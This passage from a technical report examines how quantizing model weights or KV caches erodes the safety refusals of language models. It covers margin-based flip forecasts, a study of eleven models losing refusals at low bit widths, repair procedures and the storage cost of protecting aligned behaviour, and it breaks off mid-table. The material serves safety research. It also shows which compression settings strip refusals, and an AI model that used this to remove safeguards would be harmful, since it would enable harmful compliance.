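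Compression can change some of a model's decisions even if the alignment update survives. If a prompt is near the boundary between refusal and compliance, small errors anywhere in the network can flip the model's response, including errors in weights that alignment training never changed. Kaya's copies had errors in around 200 matrices, and even random errors moved Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by several points.

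The calculation also covers only one matrix, whereas a model passes each matrix's output through nonlinear steps and further layers. Consider a neuron that passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. If the update raises its input to 0.05 and rounding errors lower it by 0.1, the neuron outputs zero and passes none of the update's effect to later layers. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that errors grow and accumulate from layer to layer. The paper compares 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and finds that they tended to fail on the same texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. Kaya found that different methods' errors in the weights point in largely different directions, so the network itself evidently makes some inputs fragile, whichever errors it receives.

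The linear argument fails at 2 bits. Evenly spaced levels would be five times as far apart as at 4 bits, but the error's component along the update would still be 82 times smaller than the update, so refusals should survive easily. In practice, ordinary 2-bit quantization often ruins the whole model. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, treat this collapse as a separate kind of failure from the gradual loss of signal at higher precision.

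Refusals can also disappear at 4 bits while the refusal direction remains. The direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's in every AWQ and GPTQ copy that Kadadekar examined, including those that had lost the most refusals. Kaya found that the 4-bit errors moved the models' internal activity along the refusal direction as expected, towards compliance in Qwen2.5-3B and towards refusal in Llama-3.2-3B. But the activity in several other copies of Qwen2.5-3B moved nearly as far, and those copies did not comply any more often.

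## Predicting the failing bit width before deployment

A paired test can reveal that a compressed copy has lost its refusals, but only after someone has built the copy and judged its replies. A forecast based mainly on the original model would take less work and come earlier. Kaya found that neither bit width nor likelihood predicted which copies would shift, so the forecast has to use something closer to the model's choice between refusing and complying. The obvious candidate is the refusal margin, which measures how much more likely the model is to refuse a given prompt than to comply with it.

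### A forecast from refusal margins

One way to define the margin is

m = ln( P(refuse) / P(comply) ),

where the two probabilities are the model's own. A margin of 4 means that refusing is about 55 times as likely as complying. At zero the two are equally likely, and below zero a model that always picks the likelier option complies.

Compression adds some error to the margin. Suppose the error is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A refusal flips if the error is negative and larger than m, which happens with probability

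P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A margin of 2σ flips 2.3% of the time, and a margin of σ/2 flips 31% of the time.

Forecasting a bit width also requires knowing how σ grows. Each bit removed roughly doubles the typical rounding error. If the errors are small enough that the margin changes in proportion to them, σ doubles too.

Take an invented model whose margins on harmful prompts follow a bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5, and let σ be 0.8 at 4 bits. If the errors are independent of the margins, their variances add, so the share of prompts with a negative margin after compression is

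Φ( −4 / √(1.5² + σ²) ).

| Precision | σ | Prompts with a negative margin |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0 | 0.4% |
| 4 bits | 0.8 | 0.9% |
| 3 bits | 1.6 | 3.4% |
| 2 bits | 3.2 | 12.9% |

If the developer tolerates a loss of 5 percentage points, the forecast is that the 3-bit copy passes and the 2-bit copy fails.

If every margin doubles, the mean becomes 8 and the standard deviation 3. The model still complies with 0.4% of the prompts at 16 bits, but at 2 bits it complies with only 3.4%, the same rate as the original example at 3 bits. Two models with the same refusal rate at 16 bits can therefore fail one bit apart, and testing the uncompressed models would not distinguish them if the test recorded only refusals.

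The forecast depends on the few prompts with margins near zero, where a bell curve may fit badly. It is safer to measure m on each prompt and average Φ(−m/σ) over the prompts. For small errors, even the Gaussian assumption is unnecessary. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* derives the approximation

flip rate ≈ ρ(0) · E|Δm| / 2,

where ρ(0) is the share of decisions per unit of margin close to zero and E|Δm| is the average size of the change in margin. If 2% of decisions lie within one unit of the boundary and the average change is 0.5, about 0.5% of them flip. The factor of 2 is there because only changes towards the boundary can flip a decision. In 372 compressed or perturbed configurations, the median share of changes in that direction was 50.4%, so there was no general drift. These were choices of the next token in ordinary text, however, and refusals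 could behave differently.

Some evidence also supports the doubling of σ. Xu and colleagues measured the squared error in the KV cache of nine models at several precisions. In eight of them, it grew by a factor of 3.4 to 4.9 for each bit removed between 6 and 3 bits, close to the factor of 4 expected if the error doubles. Between 3 and 2 bits it grew by a factor of at most 2.9, and in one model it did not grow at all. These are errors in cached numbers, and nobody seems to have checked whether σ for refusal margins also doubles. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports abrupt changes in model behaviour at low bit widths, so extrapolating to 2 bits is particularly risky.

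### Why the opening words matter

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why a single margin can often represent a refusal, even though the refusal may run to hundreds of tokens. On 330 harmful instructions, two aligned chat models opened about 96% of their replies with stock refusal phrases. Along harmful answers, the predictions of aligned models differed from those of their base models far more on the first few tokens than on later ones.

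The opening of a reply also strongly influences the rest. Llama-2-7B, a base model with no alignment training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", that fell to 2.1%. Pretraining text rarely continues a refusal by granting the request, so a model that has begun to refuse tends to go on refusing.

Qi and colleagues blame the training methods. People who write example replies rarely start with harmful advice and then refuse, so supervised training includes few examples of this. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these almost always open with a refusal, the model gets little practice at refusing after any other opening.

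A forecaster can start with the margin at the opening of the reply, comparing the total probability of common refusing openings with that of common complying ones. How well this works may depend on the model. With a quantized cache, Qwen-2.5-7B's replies always diverged from the original model's at the first token, while Mistral-7B's diverged at positions from 1 to 31. A first-token margin would miss a decision that changes at token 20.

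### The test on reward models

Shewale and colleagues tested the margin formula directly, although on preferences instead of refusals. The margin here is the difference between the scores a reward model gives two answers. They calculated σ from how much the margins changed under quantization, without fitting it to the flips. They tested eight reward models with up to 8 billion weights, most of them with four 4-bit methods, for a total of 30 settings.

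The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 cases, typically by 20 to 45%. For the smallest model in one of the formats, it predicted that 11.8% of new comparisons would flip, and 7.5% did. For an 8-billion-weight model, it predicted 2.1%, and 1.2% flipped. Consistently overestimating flips is tolerable in a safety forecast because it errs on the side of caution, but Shewale and colleagues could not explain why it happened, so the formula may not overestimate elsewhere.

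The formula did explain why small models are more fragile. In the Qwen3 family, σ fell from 34% of the spread of the margins at 0.6 billion weights to 10% at 8 billion. Between 89 and 100% of the flips occurred in comparisons with a margin below 2σ, and the share of such comparisons fell from 24.9% to 7.0% over the same range of sizes.

Shewale and colleagues also tested chat models as judges, which read both answers and reply "A" or "B". The margin is the difference between the model's scores for the two letters. The formula predicted too few flips in two of six settings. With simple 4-bit rounding, it predicted that Qwen2.5-3B would change 23.6% of its verdicts, but the model changed 37.6%. Many of the extra flips had margins of 3 to 5 times σ, where Gaussian error should cause almost none. A chat model choosing how to begin its reply is more like these judges than like a reward model,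 which outputs a single number, so the failures matter more for refusal than the successes do.

Margins were much better at ranking decisions by how likely they were to flip than at predicting how many would flip. Given a comparison that flipped and one that didn't, the one that flipped had the smaller margin 92.7% of the time. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found a similar pattern in two models that choose between stated options. For one of them, 16.3% of the questions had a top probability below 0.7, and these accounted for 86 to 90% of the flips in its two 4-bit copies. One 4-bit copy still changed its answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident. Outside language models, *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) also reports that margins that are small relative to a measured error predict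 flips in held-out data.

Shewale and colleagues measured the flip rate on a few hundred problems and used it to predict the rate on the rest of the benchmark. This prediction was off by 0.99 percentage points on average, compared with 2.35 for the Gaussian formula. The formula did better on problems with deliberately misleading answers. With σ taken from the standard benchmark, it predicted their flip rate to within 0.59 points, while the prediction from counted flips was off by 3.40. A simple curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the formula, so the formula's advantage seems to come from using the new problems' margins rather than from the Gaussian shape.

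Both methods needed scores from the compressed model. Shewale and colleagues also used σ at the bit width where they had measured it, so they did not test the doubling rule. The formula predicts how many decisions will flip, but not whether the flips will do harm. With the same quantizer and the same misleading answers, one judge became easier to fool and another harder.

### Shrinking margins and drift

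*Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) offers an alternative to random error. As Kaya summarizes it, the study covers sixteen models and finds that quantization shrinks decision margins instead of adding random noise, with different effects on different kinds of decision. (This is separate from the shrinkage rule for adapters, which concerns the strength of an update.) If the shrinkage is roughly linear, the margin after compression is

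m′ = c·m + b + error,

where c is below 1 if margins shrink, and b is a drift that all prompts share. The flip probability for a refusal becomes Φ(−(c·m + b)/σ).

Shrinking the margins makes a given amount of noise more likely to push them below zero. Shrinkage alone can't change a margin's sign, because it multiplies the margin by a positive number. In the invented model at 3 bits, halving the margins has the same effect as doubling σ, so the share below zero rises from 3.4% to 12.9%.

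A small drift can also move the threshold. Suppose b is −0.5 at 4 bits and doubles along with σ. The share below zero is then 2.0% at 4 bits, which would probably cause no alarm, but 8.6% at 3 bits. The 3-bit copy, which passed in the original forecast, now fails.

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, tested the linear rule on a 421-million-weight model that reads a text and a question and picks one of several options. For copies made by rounding the weights, the fitted line predicted the flip rate on held-out items to within 1.1 points. The margins mainly shifted by an offset and did not shrink. For copies made by deleting layers or other parts of the model, the error reached 9 points. Shewale and colleagues found that margins did shrink in some reward models, but adding c and b improved the held-out forecast in only 17 of 30 settings, little better than chance.

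*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) provides the evidence closest to refusal. According to Kaya, the study compared real 4-bit rounding errors with evenly spread random noise and looked at the margin of the first token. The refusals that broke had the weakest margins at full precision, as the margin model implies, but the noise model predicted too few flips. Margins should therefore identify the vulnerable prompts, but σ from random noise would probably understate how many of them fail.

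### Eleven models with a compressed cache

Xu and colleagues found the widest range of failing bit widths in their experiments on the KV cache, which covered eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. They used five prompt sets totalling 1,894 prompts, and a language model judge labelled each reply as refusal or compliance. The table covers AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Its last three columns give the share of the original model's refusals that became compliance.

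| Model | Refusals at 16 bits | Lost at 4 bits | Lost at 3 bits | Lost at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 96.9% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 94.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% |
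| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% |

At 8 bits, no model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals on this set. On a smaller set, Qwen-2.5-7B was already failing at 6 bits, where it lost 5 of its 18 refusals, and it lost 15 at 5 bits. Xu and colleagues conclude that the failing width ranges from 2 to 6 bits.

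Part of that variation depends on how one defines failure. Mistral-7B is their main example of a silent failure, because it lost 50 of its 328 refusals (15.2%) at 4 bits while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But judging from the totals, it also gained about 44 new refusals, so its overall refusal rate barely moved, from 63.1% to 61.9%. The zero-mean margin model predicts this pattern of many changes in both directions and a small net shift for a model with many prompts near the boundary. If failure instead means a drop of at least 10 points in the refusal rate, seven of the eleven models fail only at 2 bits, three fail at 3 bits, and Qwen-2.5-7B fails at a higher bit width.

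The format matters as well as the number of bits. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% with another. It lost only 0.2% with the researchers' own evenly spaced 8-bit levels.

### Losing more than half of the refusals

The simple margin model can't explain the 2-bit column. The fraction of refusals it predicts will be lost, Φ(−m/σ), stays below one half for any positive margin m, however large σ becomes, because zero-mean Gaussian error is as likely to strengthen a refusal as to weaken it. Yet ten of the eleven models lost more than half of their refusals, and five lost over 90% at some precision.

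Gemma-2-9B is the clearest example. The squared error in its cache grew by a factor of 2.2 from 3 bits to 2, so σ should have grown by a factor of about 1.5. Since the model had lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits, zero-mean error of that size could have flipped at most about 5% of refusals at 2 bits, however the model's margins were distributed, but the model lost 91.8% of them.

Drift is one possible explanation. With σ at 1.6, a drift of −7 would push 91% of the invented model's prompts below zero. Kaya's experiments with 4-bit weights make some drift plausible, because the real rounding errors shifted compliance in a consistent direction, while random errors of the same size roughly averaged out. But a 3-bit copy has different rounding errors from a 4-bit one, so drift measured at 4 bits may poorly predict drift at 3 bits.

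A reply also contains many decisions. Suppose that a refusal survives only if the model makes the same ten choices in a row as the original, and that each choice independently has a 0.2 probability of changing. The refusal then survives with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so the model loses 89% of its refusals even though each choice changes less than half the time. The real process is less strict, because a model can change a word and still refuse. Each choice is also among many tokens instead of two, so even a single choice can change more than half the time. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* found that 94 to 100% of token choices changed when the weights had 2 bits.

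Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, show that a long sequence of decisions can also hide the damage. They tested AI agents that help simulated telephone customers by calling software tools. With 4-bit weights, the share of Gemma-4-31B's calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, but its success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the agent usually recovered. When the researchers counted a conversation as a success only if it had at most two failed calls, the gap grew to 16.7 points. A model has less room to recover when it fails to refuse, since one harmful answer may be enough to do damage.

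Jang and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the uncompressed models. Models that almost never named a missing tool at 16 bits showed little or no increase at 4 bits. A related Gemma model started at 19.3%, almost the same error rate as the model that compression damaged, but rose only to 23.1%, not a significant change. A noticeable error rate at full precision suggests that a model often chooses between right and wrong outputs by a thin margin, but it does not determine whether compression will shift those choices toward the wrong ones.

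The simplest explanation for some of the largest losses is that the whole model has broken down. Qwen-2.5-7B's perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 1,800 at 6 bits and to about 45,000 at 4 bits. At 4 bits, the judge found that it refused only 10% of the harmful AdvBench requests but 97.2% of the safe requests in XSTest. A coherent model is unlikely to behave this way, and the judge may have labelled broken text according to the prompt that came before it. However, a blinded check by people is evidence against a breakdown, because they were told to count gibberish as a refusal and their labels still gave a loss of 90.5%. The published figures do not resolve this conflict.

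At 2 bits, most models in the study became worse at telling unsafe requests from safe ones. Yi-1.5-9B, for example, lost 54.9% of its refusals on the unsafe XSTest prompts, while its refusal rate on the safe ones rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. A general shift towards compliance would have reduced refusals of both kinds of prompt. The results fit Zhou and colleagues' distinction between a gradual loss of signal and a collapse of computation. A forecast based on small errors covers only the gradual loss.

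### Why refusal may fail before perplexity

The geometric explanation mentioned earlier is that refusal depends on a few directions in the model's activity, while perplexity averages over all of them. Xu and colleagues also put this into a formula. Let h be a list of d numbers that describes the activity at some point in the network, and let S be the few directions that matter for refusal. They define

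α = (energy per direction in S) / (average energy per direction in h),

where energy is the sum of squares. If quantization spreads its noise evenly over all directions, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for refusal is

SNR(S) = α · SNR(all).

With a ratio of 1,000 for the whole activity and an α of 0.01, the ratio for refusal is only 10.

Xu and colleagues write that if refusal directions carry far less energy than average, an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain the difference in vulnerability they observed. Even measuring α would not be enough to predict the failing bit width, because a weak signal can still be reliable if the refusal margin is large compared with the noise that reaches it.

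### Predicting which repair will work

The practical part of the study is a procedure called Per-Channel Reduction (PCR). A channel is a position in the key and value lists, and a few channels have much larger ranges than the others. If all the channels in a layer share one scale, these outliers make the rounding coarser for the rest. Suppose one channel has a range of 80 and another, which matters for refusal, has a range of 2. A shared 4-bit scale has 15 intervals, each 5.3 wide, so the second channel's whole range fits inside one interval and the channel loses nearly all its information. If that channel had its own scale, its intervals would be 0.13 wide.

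Separate scales help much less if the channels that matter for refusal are themselves the ones with the large ranges. For squared error, Xu and colleagues prove that the reduction from separate scales is

1 − (average of R_c² over the refusal channels) / R²,

where R_c is the range of channel c and R is the largest range in the layer. In the example the reduction is 99.9%. If the refusal channel had a range of 72 instead of 2, it would be 19%. The practical measure uses lost refusals in place of squared error:

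PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a scale per channel) / (flip rate with one shared scale).

The procedure has four steps and takes about 35 minutes on a graphics processor.

1. Quantize the cache of one layer at a time, on at least 50 prompts, and find the critical layer, where the most refusals flip.
2. Count the layers in which more than 10% and more than 20% of refusals flip. Four or more layers above 20% suggest that refusal depends on many layers, so repairing one will not be enough.
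3. At the critical layer, compare a shared scale with separate scales on about 20 prompts and calculate PCR.
4. Choose the repair. If PCR is below 30%, keep the critical layers at 16 bits. If it is above 70% and few layers are affected, give each group of 64 channels its own scale. In other cases, combine the two.

The next table gives AdvBench results for the nine main models, each at the precision where it was repaired. Recovery is the share of lost refusals that the repair restored.

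| Model | PCR | Bits | Repair | Refusals lost before | After | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.5% | 4 | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 97.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 2 | Groups of 64 | 91.8% | 2.7% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 75.0% | 2 | Groups of 64 | 46.2% | 2.5% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 87.5% | 3 | Groups of 64 | 51.6% | 7.6% | 85.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.6% | 3 | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 84.2% |
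| Yi-1.5-9B | 50.0% | 3 | Groups of 64 | 19.9% | 5.4% | 72.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 88.9% | 4 | Groups of 64 | 10.2% | 4.2% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.9% | 4 | Groups of 64 | 15.2% | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.0% | 4 | Groups of 64 | 0.8% | 0.2% | Too few losses |

A repair that works for one model can do little for another. For Qwen-2.5-7B, groups of 64 reduced the loss only from 90.3% to 88.2%, while keeping two layers at 16 bits nearly eliminated it. For Gemma-2-9B, protecting the first two layers left a loss of 79.2%, while groups of 64 reduced it to 2.7%.

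Xu and colleagues say that PCR predicted the right direction for all nine models, but the repairs in the table do not always follow the rule in step 4. Under that rule, Qwen-2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Yi-1.5-9B should have received the combined repair because their PCR is moderate, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B should have received it because many of their layers are affected. The results show that a good repair existed for most models, but they are weaker evidence that following the rule would have led to it.

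The researchers also tested the procedure on OLMo-2-7B, which comes from a model family they had not used. PCR was 100% at its critical layer, the rule selected groups of 64, and the repair recovered 97.2% of the lost refusals. This success is modest because groups of 64 were also the repair for seven of the nine earlier models, so always recommending them would have worked here too. In a further test with KIVI, a quantizer that gives each key channel its own scale, PCR did not consistently predict how much would be recovered at 2 bits. Gemma-2-9B recovered 96.8%, but DeepSeek-7B, with a PCR of 87.5%, recovered only 22.1%.

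### Why a repair is not a threshold

PCR can't forecast the failing bit width, because the procedure starts from a chosen bit width and only works if refusals have already flipped there. If no refusals flip at the critical layer, the formula divides zero by zero. A high PCR also doesn't mean a model is robust. Gemma-2-9B and DeepSeek-7B both have high values, but one kept its refusals at 3 bits and the other lost half of them.

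The layer scan in step 1 comes closer to forecasting the threshold. At 3 bits, quantizing the critical layer alone flipped 68.8% of Qwen-2.5-7B's refusals, 34.2% of Mistral-7B's and 33.3% of DeepSeek-7B's, but only 8.3% of Mistral-Small-24B's and 5.4% of Gemma-2-9B's. The models also began to fail in that order, by Xu and colleagues' count. Qwen-2.5-72B is an exception, because quantizing one layer flipped 51.9% of its refusals, but the model was safe at 3 bits with the whole cache quantized. The pattern is visible only in hindsight, and the study did not propose it as a forecast, but it would be worth testing on new models.

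### A protocol for a real forecast

No published study seems to have predicted the bit width at which refusals fail before testing the compressed models. Such a study would need someone to write down the prediction before anyone has seen the results.

The forecaster would first specify the model, the codec and its settings, the software that runs the copy, the bit widths and the largest acceptable loss of refusals. The settings are essential because results at the same bit width depend on them. When Khan and Tiwari rounded the weights of their model to 4 bits, 76% of its decisions changed with one scale per matrix, 9.6% with one per channel and 5.5% with one for every 32 weights. They also found that a 4-bit copy changed 4.3% of decisions on familiar kinds of question and 21.4% on unfamiliar ones, so the forecaster also needs to name the kinds of prompt the forecast covers, including harmless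 ones to test for over-refusal.

The forecaster next measures the original model's refusal margin on every prompt, including those in the final test, which is legitimate because no compressed model is involved. The best available way to estimate σ is probably to make one mildly compressed copy, at 5 or 6 bits for example, compare its margins with the original's on separate calibration prompts, and fit c, b and σ. Doubling σ for each further bit removed gives a predicted loss at 4, 3 and 2 bits, and the predicted threshold is the lowest width with an acceptable loss. The forecaster also has to choose an assumption about the drift b in advance, such as no drift or drift that doubles with σ.

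The written prediction should include a range for the loss at each width, and a public registry should hold a dated copy. Khan and Tiwari's table of ten predictions, each with a verdict, is a good example to follow. It includes failed predictions, such as one about the order of compression methods that did not hold for a model built on a different pretrained encoder.

The prediction also needs to be compared with simple baselines. One assumes that every model fails at the same width. Predicting 2 bits for all of Xu and colleagues' models would have been right for seven of eleven, by the count of net losses above. Other baselines are a fixed limit on perplexity and the flip rate measured on the mildly compressed copy.

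The size of the test should also be fixed in advance. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula to quantization. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the smallest detectable shift is at most

2.8 · √(churn / number of prompts).

If 15% of decisions flip, 1,000 prompts are enough to detect a shift of 3.4 points. That is sensitive enough for a limit of 5 points but not for a limit of 2.

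Researchers should run the more heavily compressed copies only after that, and have the replies judged by someone who doesn't know which copy produced each one. Several results would count against the forecast.

- The observed loss falls outside the stated range at any width the forecast covers.
- The predicted threshold is wrong by a bit or more in many models, or is right no more often than the constant guess. If that guess is right 64% of the time, a method with no better odds would still get at least 17 of 20 models right about 4% of the time, so 17 would be a reasonable bar.
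- Refusals with margins above 3σ flip much more often than the predicted 0.13%. The Gaussian shape would then be wrong, as it was for some of the judges, even if the total happened to be close.
- More than half of the refusals flip when the forecast assumed no drift. No value of σ could rescue that forecast.

A forecaster who changes σ or the list of refusing openings after seeing the results has made a new forecast and needs new models to test it.

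## Counting the extra bits needed to protect aligned behaviour

If a forecast or a paired test shows that a compressed copy loses too many refusals, its maker can repair it, often by making the file larger. Suppose a compressor meets its ordinary quality target, such as a limit on perplexity, with a file of S bits. Let S′ be the smallest size at which a repaired copy also stays within set limits on lost refusals and over-refusal. The protection cost is

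C = S′ − S,

or zero if a repair works without enlarging the file. A cheaper repair may always exist, so a measured cost is an upper bound.

One possible repair is to leave the compressed copy alone and add a short code that restores the refusals. If θ̂ stands for the compressed copy, then in principle

C ≤ L(ε | θ̂),

where L is the behavioural description length from earlier, with the quality target included among the limits on error. If the copy still follows the 62-character instruction to refuse harmful requests, and that is enough to pass the test, protection costs at most 496 bits. Most published repairs instead store some weights more precisely or change their rounded values.

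### Dividing a fixed number of bits

Extra precision does more good in some weights than in others. Divide the weights into equal groups, and let σ_i² be the variance of the weights in group i and w_i the harm done by a given squared error there. At b_i bits per weight, the squared error is roughly proportional to σ_i² · 2^(−2b_i). The best allocation therefore

minimizes Σ w_i σ_i² 2^(−2b_i), with the average of the b_i fixed at b̄.

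At the best allocation, moving a small fraction of a bit from one group to another can't reduce the total. A little more precision must then reduce the weighted error equally in every group. The rate of reduction is 2 ln 2 · w_i σ_i² 2^(−2b_i), so the weighted errors themselves must be equal. Solving for the bits gives

b_i = b̄ + ½ log2(w_i σ_i² / G),

where G is the geometric mean of w_i σ_i² over all groups.

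A group with 100 times the weighted variance of another therefore gets ½ log2(100), or about 3.3, more bits. If there are two such groups and the average is 4 bits, one gets 5.66 bits and the other 2.34. The total weighted error is then a fifth of what it would be with 4 bits for both. Matching that error with equal widths would take 5.17 bits for each group.

In practice, codecs often use whole-number bit widths, which can turn a good allocation into a bad one. If the average must be exactly 3 bits, raising one block of weights to 4 bits means lowering another of the same size to 2. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (2026) reports that such an allocation raised GPT-2's perplexity from 38 to 86, because a single 2-bit block can account for most of the total error. On the larger Mistral-7B, uneven allocation at 3 bits undid 77 to 90% of the perplexity increase caused by uniform rounding.

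### Radio with a safety term

Radio, the method by Young mentioned earlier, applies this rule to language models. It measures w_i as G_i², the variance of the gradients of the model's output with respect to the weights in group i. A large value means that small errors in those weights change the output a lot. The number of bits is

B_i = ½ log2(2 ln 2 · G_i² σ_i² / V),

limited to between 0 and 8. V acts as the price of a bit, and a group gets more precision as long as the reduction in error is worth the price. If the total exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises V. It then rounds the weights, measures the gradients again on the rounded model and repeats the process up to 64 times.

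Measuring sensitivities again matters because, as *MixQuant* (2026) points out, those from a full-precision network do not reflect those of the fully quantized network. Radio also spaces its quantization levels more closely where more weights fall, and corrects the average error that rounding adds to each layer's output.

Young used 128 samples of web text for calibration. Llama 2 7B's perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.57 at 4 bits and to 6.04 at 3 bits. Scales and group labels add about 1% to the weight bits with groups of 512 and about 10% with groups of 64.

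This procedure does not measure refusals. Web text rarely calls for a refusal, so weights that matter mainly for refusing could have small gradients and receive few bits. In two of the OPT models that Young compressed to 4 bits, about 2% of the columns received no bits, but nobody has tested whether such columns affect refusals.

A safety term would change w_i. Let s_i² be the mean squared gradient of the refusal margin, measured on both harmful and harmless prompts. If rounding errors are small and independent, the expected squared change in the margin is the sum of s_i² times the squared error in each weight. Adding this to the ordinary distortion with a multiplier μ gives

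w_i = G_i² + μ s_i².

The developer would raise μ until the copy met its refusal target. This extension follows from the formula, but Young did not test it.

The allocation depends only on the relative weights. If the same groups matter for ordinary text and for refusals, the safety term multiplies every w_i by about the same factor and moves no bits between groups. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the strongest alignment directions also contribute to mathematical skill, which suggests this could happen. To protect refusals, the developer would then have to raise the average bit width of the whole model.

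Squared error also penalizes pushes towards refusal and towards compliance equally, so the term can't correct a drift in one direction. Calibrating on refusals alone would be risky, because *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) found that calibrating only on text from the target task, such as pure mathematics, consistently made quantization worse.

### Keeping 3% of the weights at 16 bits

A common and simpler form of protection keeps the most sensitive weights at 16 bits. If a model otherwise uses 4 bits per weight, protecting 3% of the weights adds

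0.03 × (16 − 4) = 0.36 bits per weight.

For 8 billion weights, this is 2.88 billion bits, or 360 MB, which enlarges a 4 GB file by 9%. If the protected weights are scattered, the file also has to record where they are. That takes at least h(0.03) = 0.19 bits per weight, or another 194 MB. Protecting whole rows or layers avoids nearly all of that 194 MB.

The allocation formula justifies 12 extra bits only if the weighted variance of the protected weights is 2^24 (about 17 million) times that of the rest. The table uses an assumed ratio of 100 and excludes the bits needed to record positions.

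| Change to a 4-bit model with 8 billion weights | Extra storage | Weighted error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 more bits for every weight | 360 MB | 39% |
| 3% of weights at 16 bits | 360 MB | 76% |
| 3% of weights at 8 bits | 120 MB | 75% |
| 3% at 7.58 bits, the rest at 4.26 | 360 MB | 82% |

Storing the protected weights at 16 bits instead of 8 triples the extra bits and removes almost no further error, because nearly all the remaining error is in the other 97% of the weights. *WINDQuant* (2026) keeps 2 to 3% of weights at 8 bits and includes them in the average bit width it reports.

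Young's results on ordinary text agree. A rival method, OWQ, keeps the most sensitive weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 2. At an average of 2.8 bits per weight and the same group size, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.26 with OWQ and 6.21 with Radio's graded bit widths.

Some safety repairs protect far more than 3% of the weights. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) scored each weight by how much more it mattered for safety and fairness than for general text, using 128 examples from each dataset. They kept the top 60% at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. That averages 11.2 bits per weight, so an 8-billion-weight model would grow from 4 GB to 11.2 GB, larger than an ordinary 8-bit copy. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits would add 2.4 GB to the 4-bit model.

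The safety results for Llama-3.1-8B are hard to interpret as protection of the original model's behaviour. On one set of harmful instructions, attacks succeeded 6.1% of the time against the original, 6.0% against plain AWQ and 4.3% against the protected copy. Plain AWQ had lost no safety on that test, so no extra bits were needed to protect it there. On harmful requests in Korean, the share of safe replies was 15.2% for the original, 9.6% with plain AWQ and 66.1% with protection. Storing weights more precisely should bring a copy closer to the original, so something else probably helped the protected copy score 51 points higher than the original. Al Hakim and colleagues found that the protected models followed ordinary instructions about as well as the originals.

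The placement of the extra bits can matter more than their number. Zhou and colleagues repaired 4-bit copies of Llama and Mistral models by keeping just the first two layers at 8 bits, for an average of 4.25 bits per weight, but they measured accuracy, not refusals. When Xu and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1-8B's cache, protecting six layers took 19% more memory and recovered none of the few refusals the model had lost.

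The 360 MB in the worked case is about 5.8 million times the length of the 496-bit instruction and about 100 times the size of the 3.5 MB rank-1 adapter described earlier. The instruction and the adapter specify only a change to a model that already works. The protected weights mostly repeat values from pretraining at higher precision, and each takes 12 more bits whether or not refusal depends on them. A developer could instead train a small adapter on the compressed copy and ship the two together. If a 3.5 MB adapter restored the refusals, it would add about 1% as much storage as protecting the weights.

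### Repair by further training

Further training can also change the rounded values themselves without changing the file size. *Q-resafe*, by Kejia Chen and colleagues, gives each prompt to both the original and the compressed model. It labels the original's reply as the better one, so no person has to judge the replies, and trains an adapter by direct preference optimization. The training changes only the weights that score highest for safety, by default the top 60%. The method then rounds the adapter's update to the same low-precision format and merges it into the compressed weights.

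The table gives results for 4-bit copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. All four methods used UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations, for training. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, and AlpacaEval is the share of comparisons it won against an older model.

| Version | Size | Attack success | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
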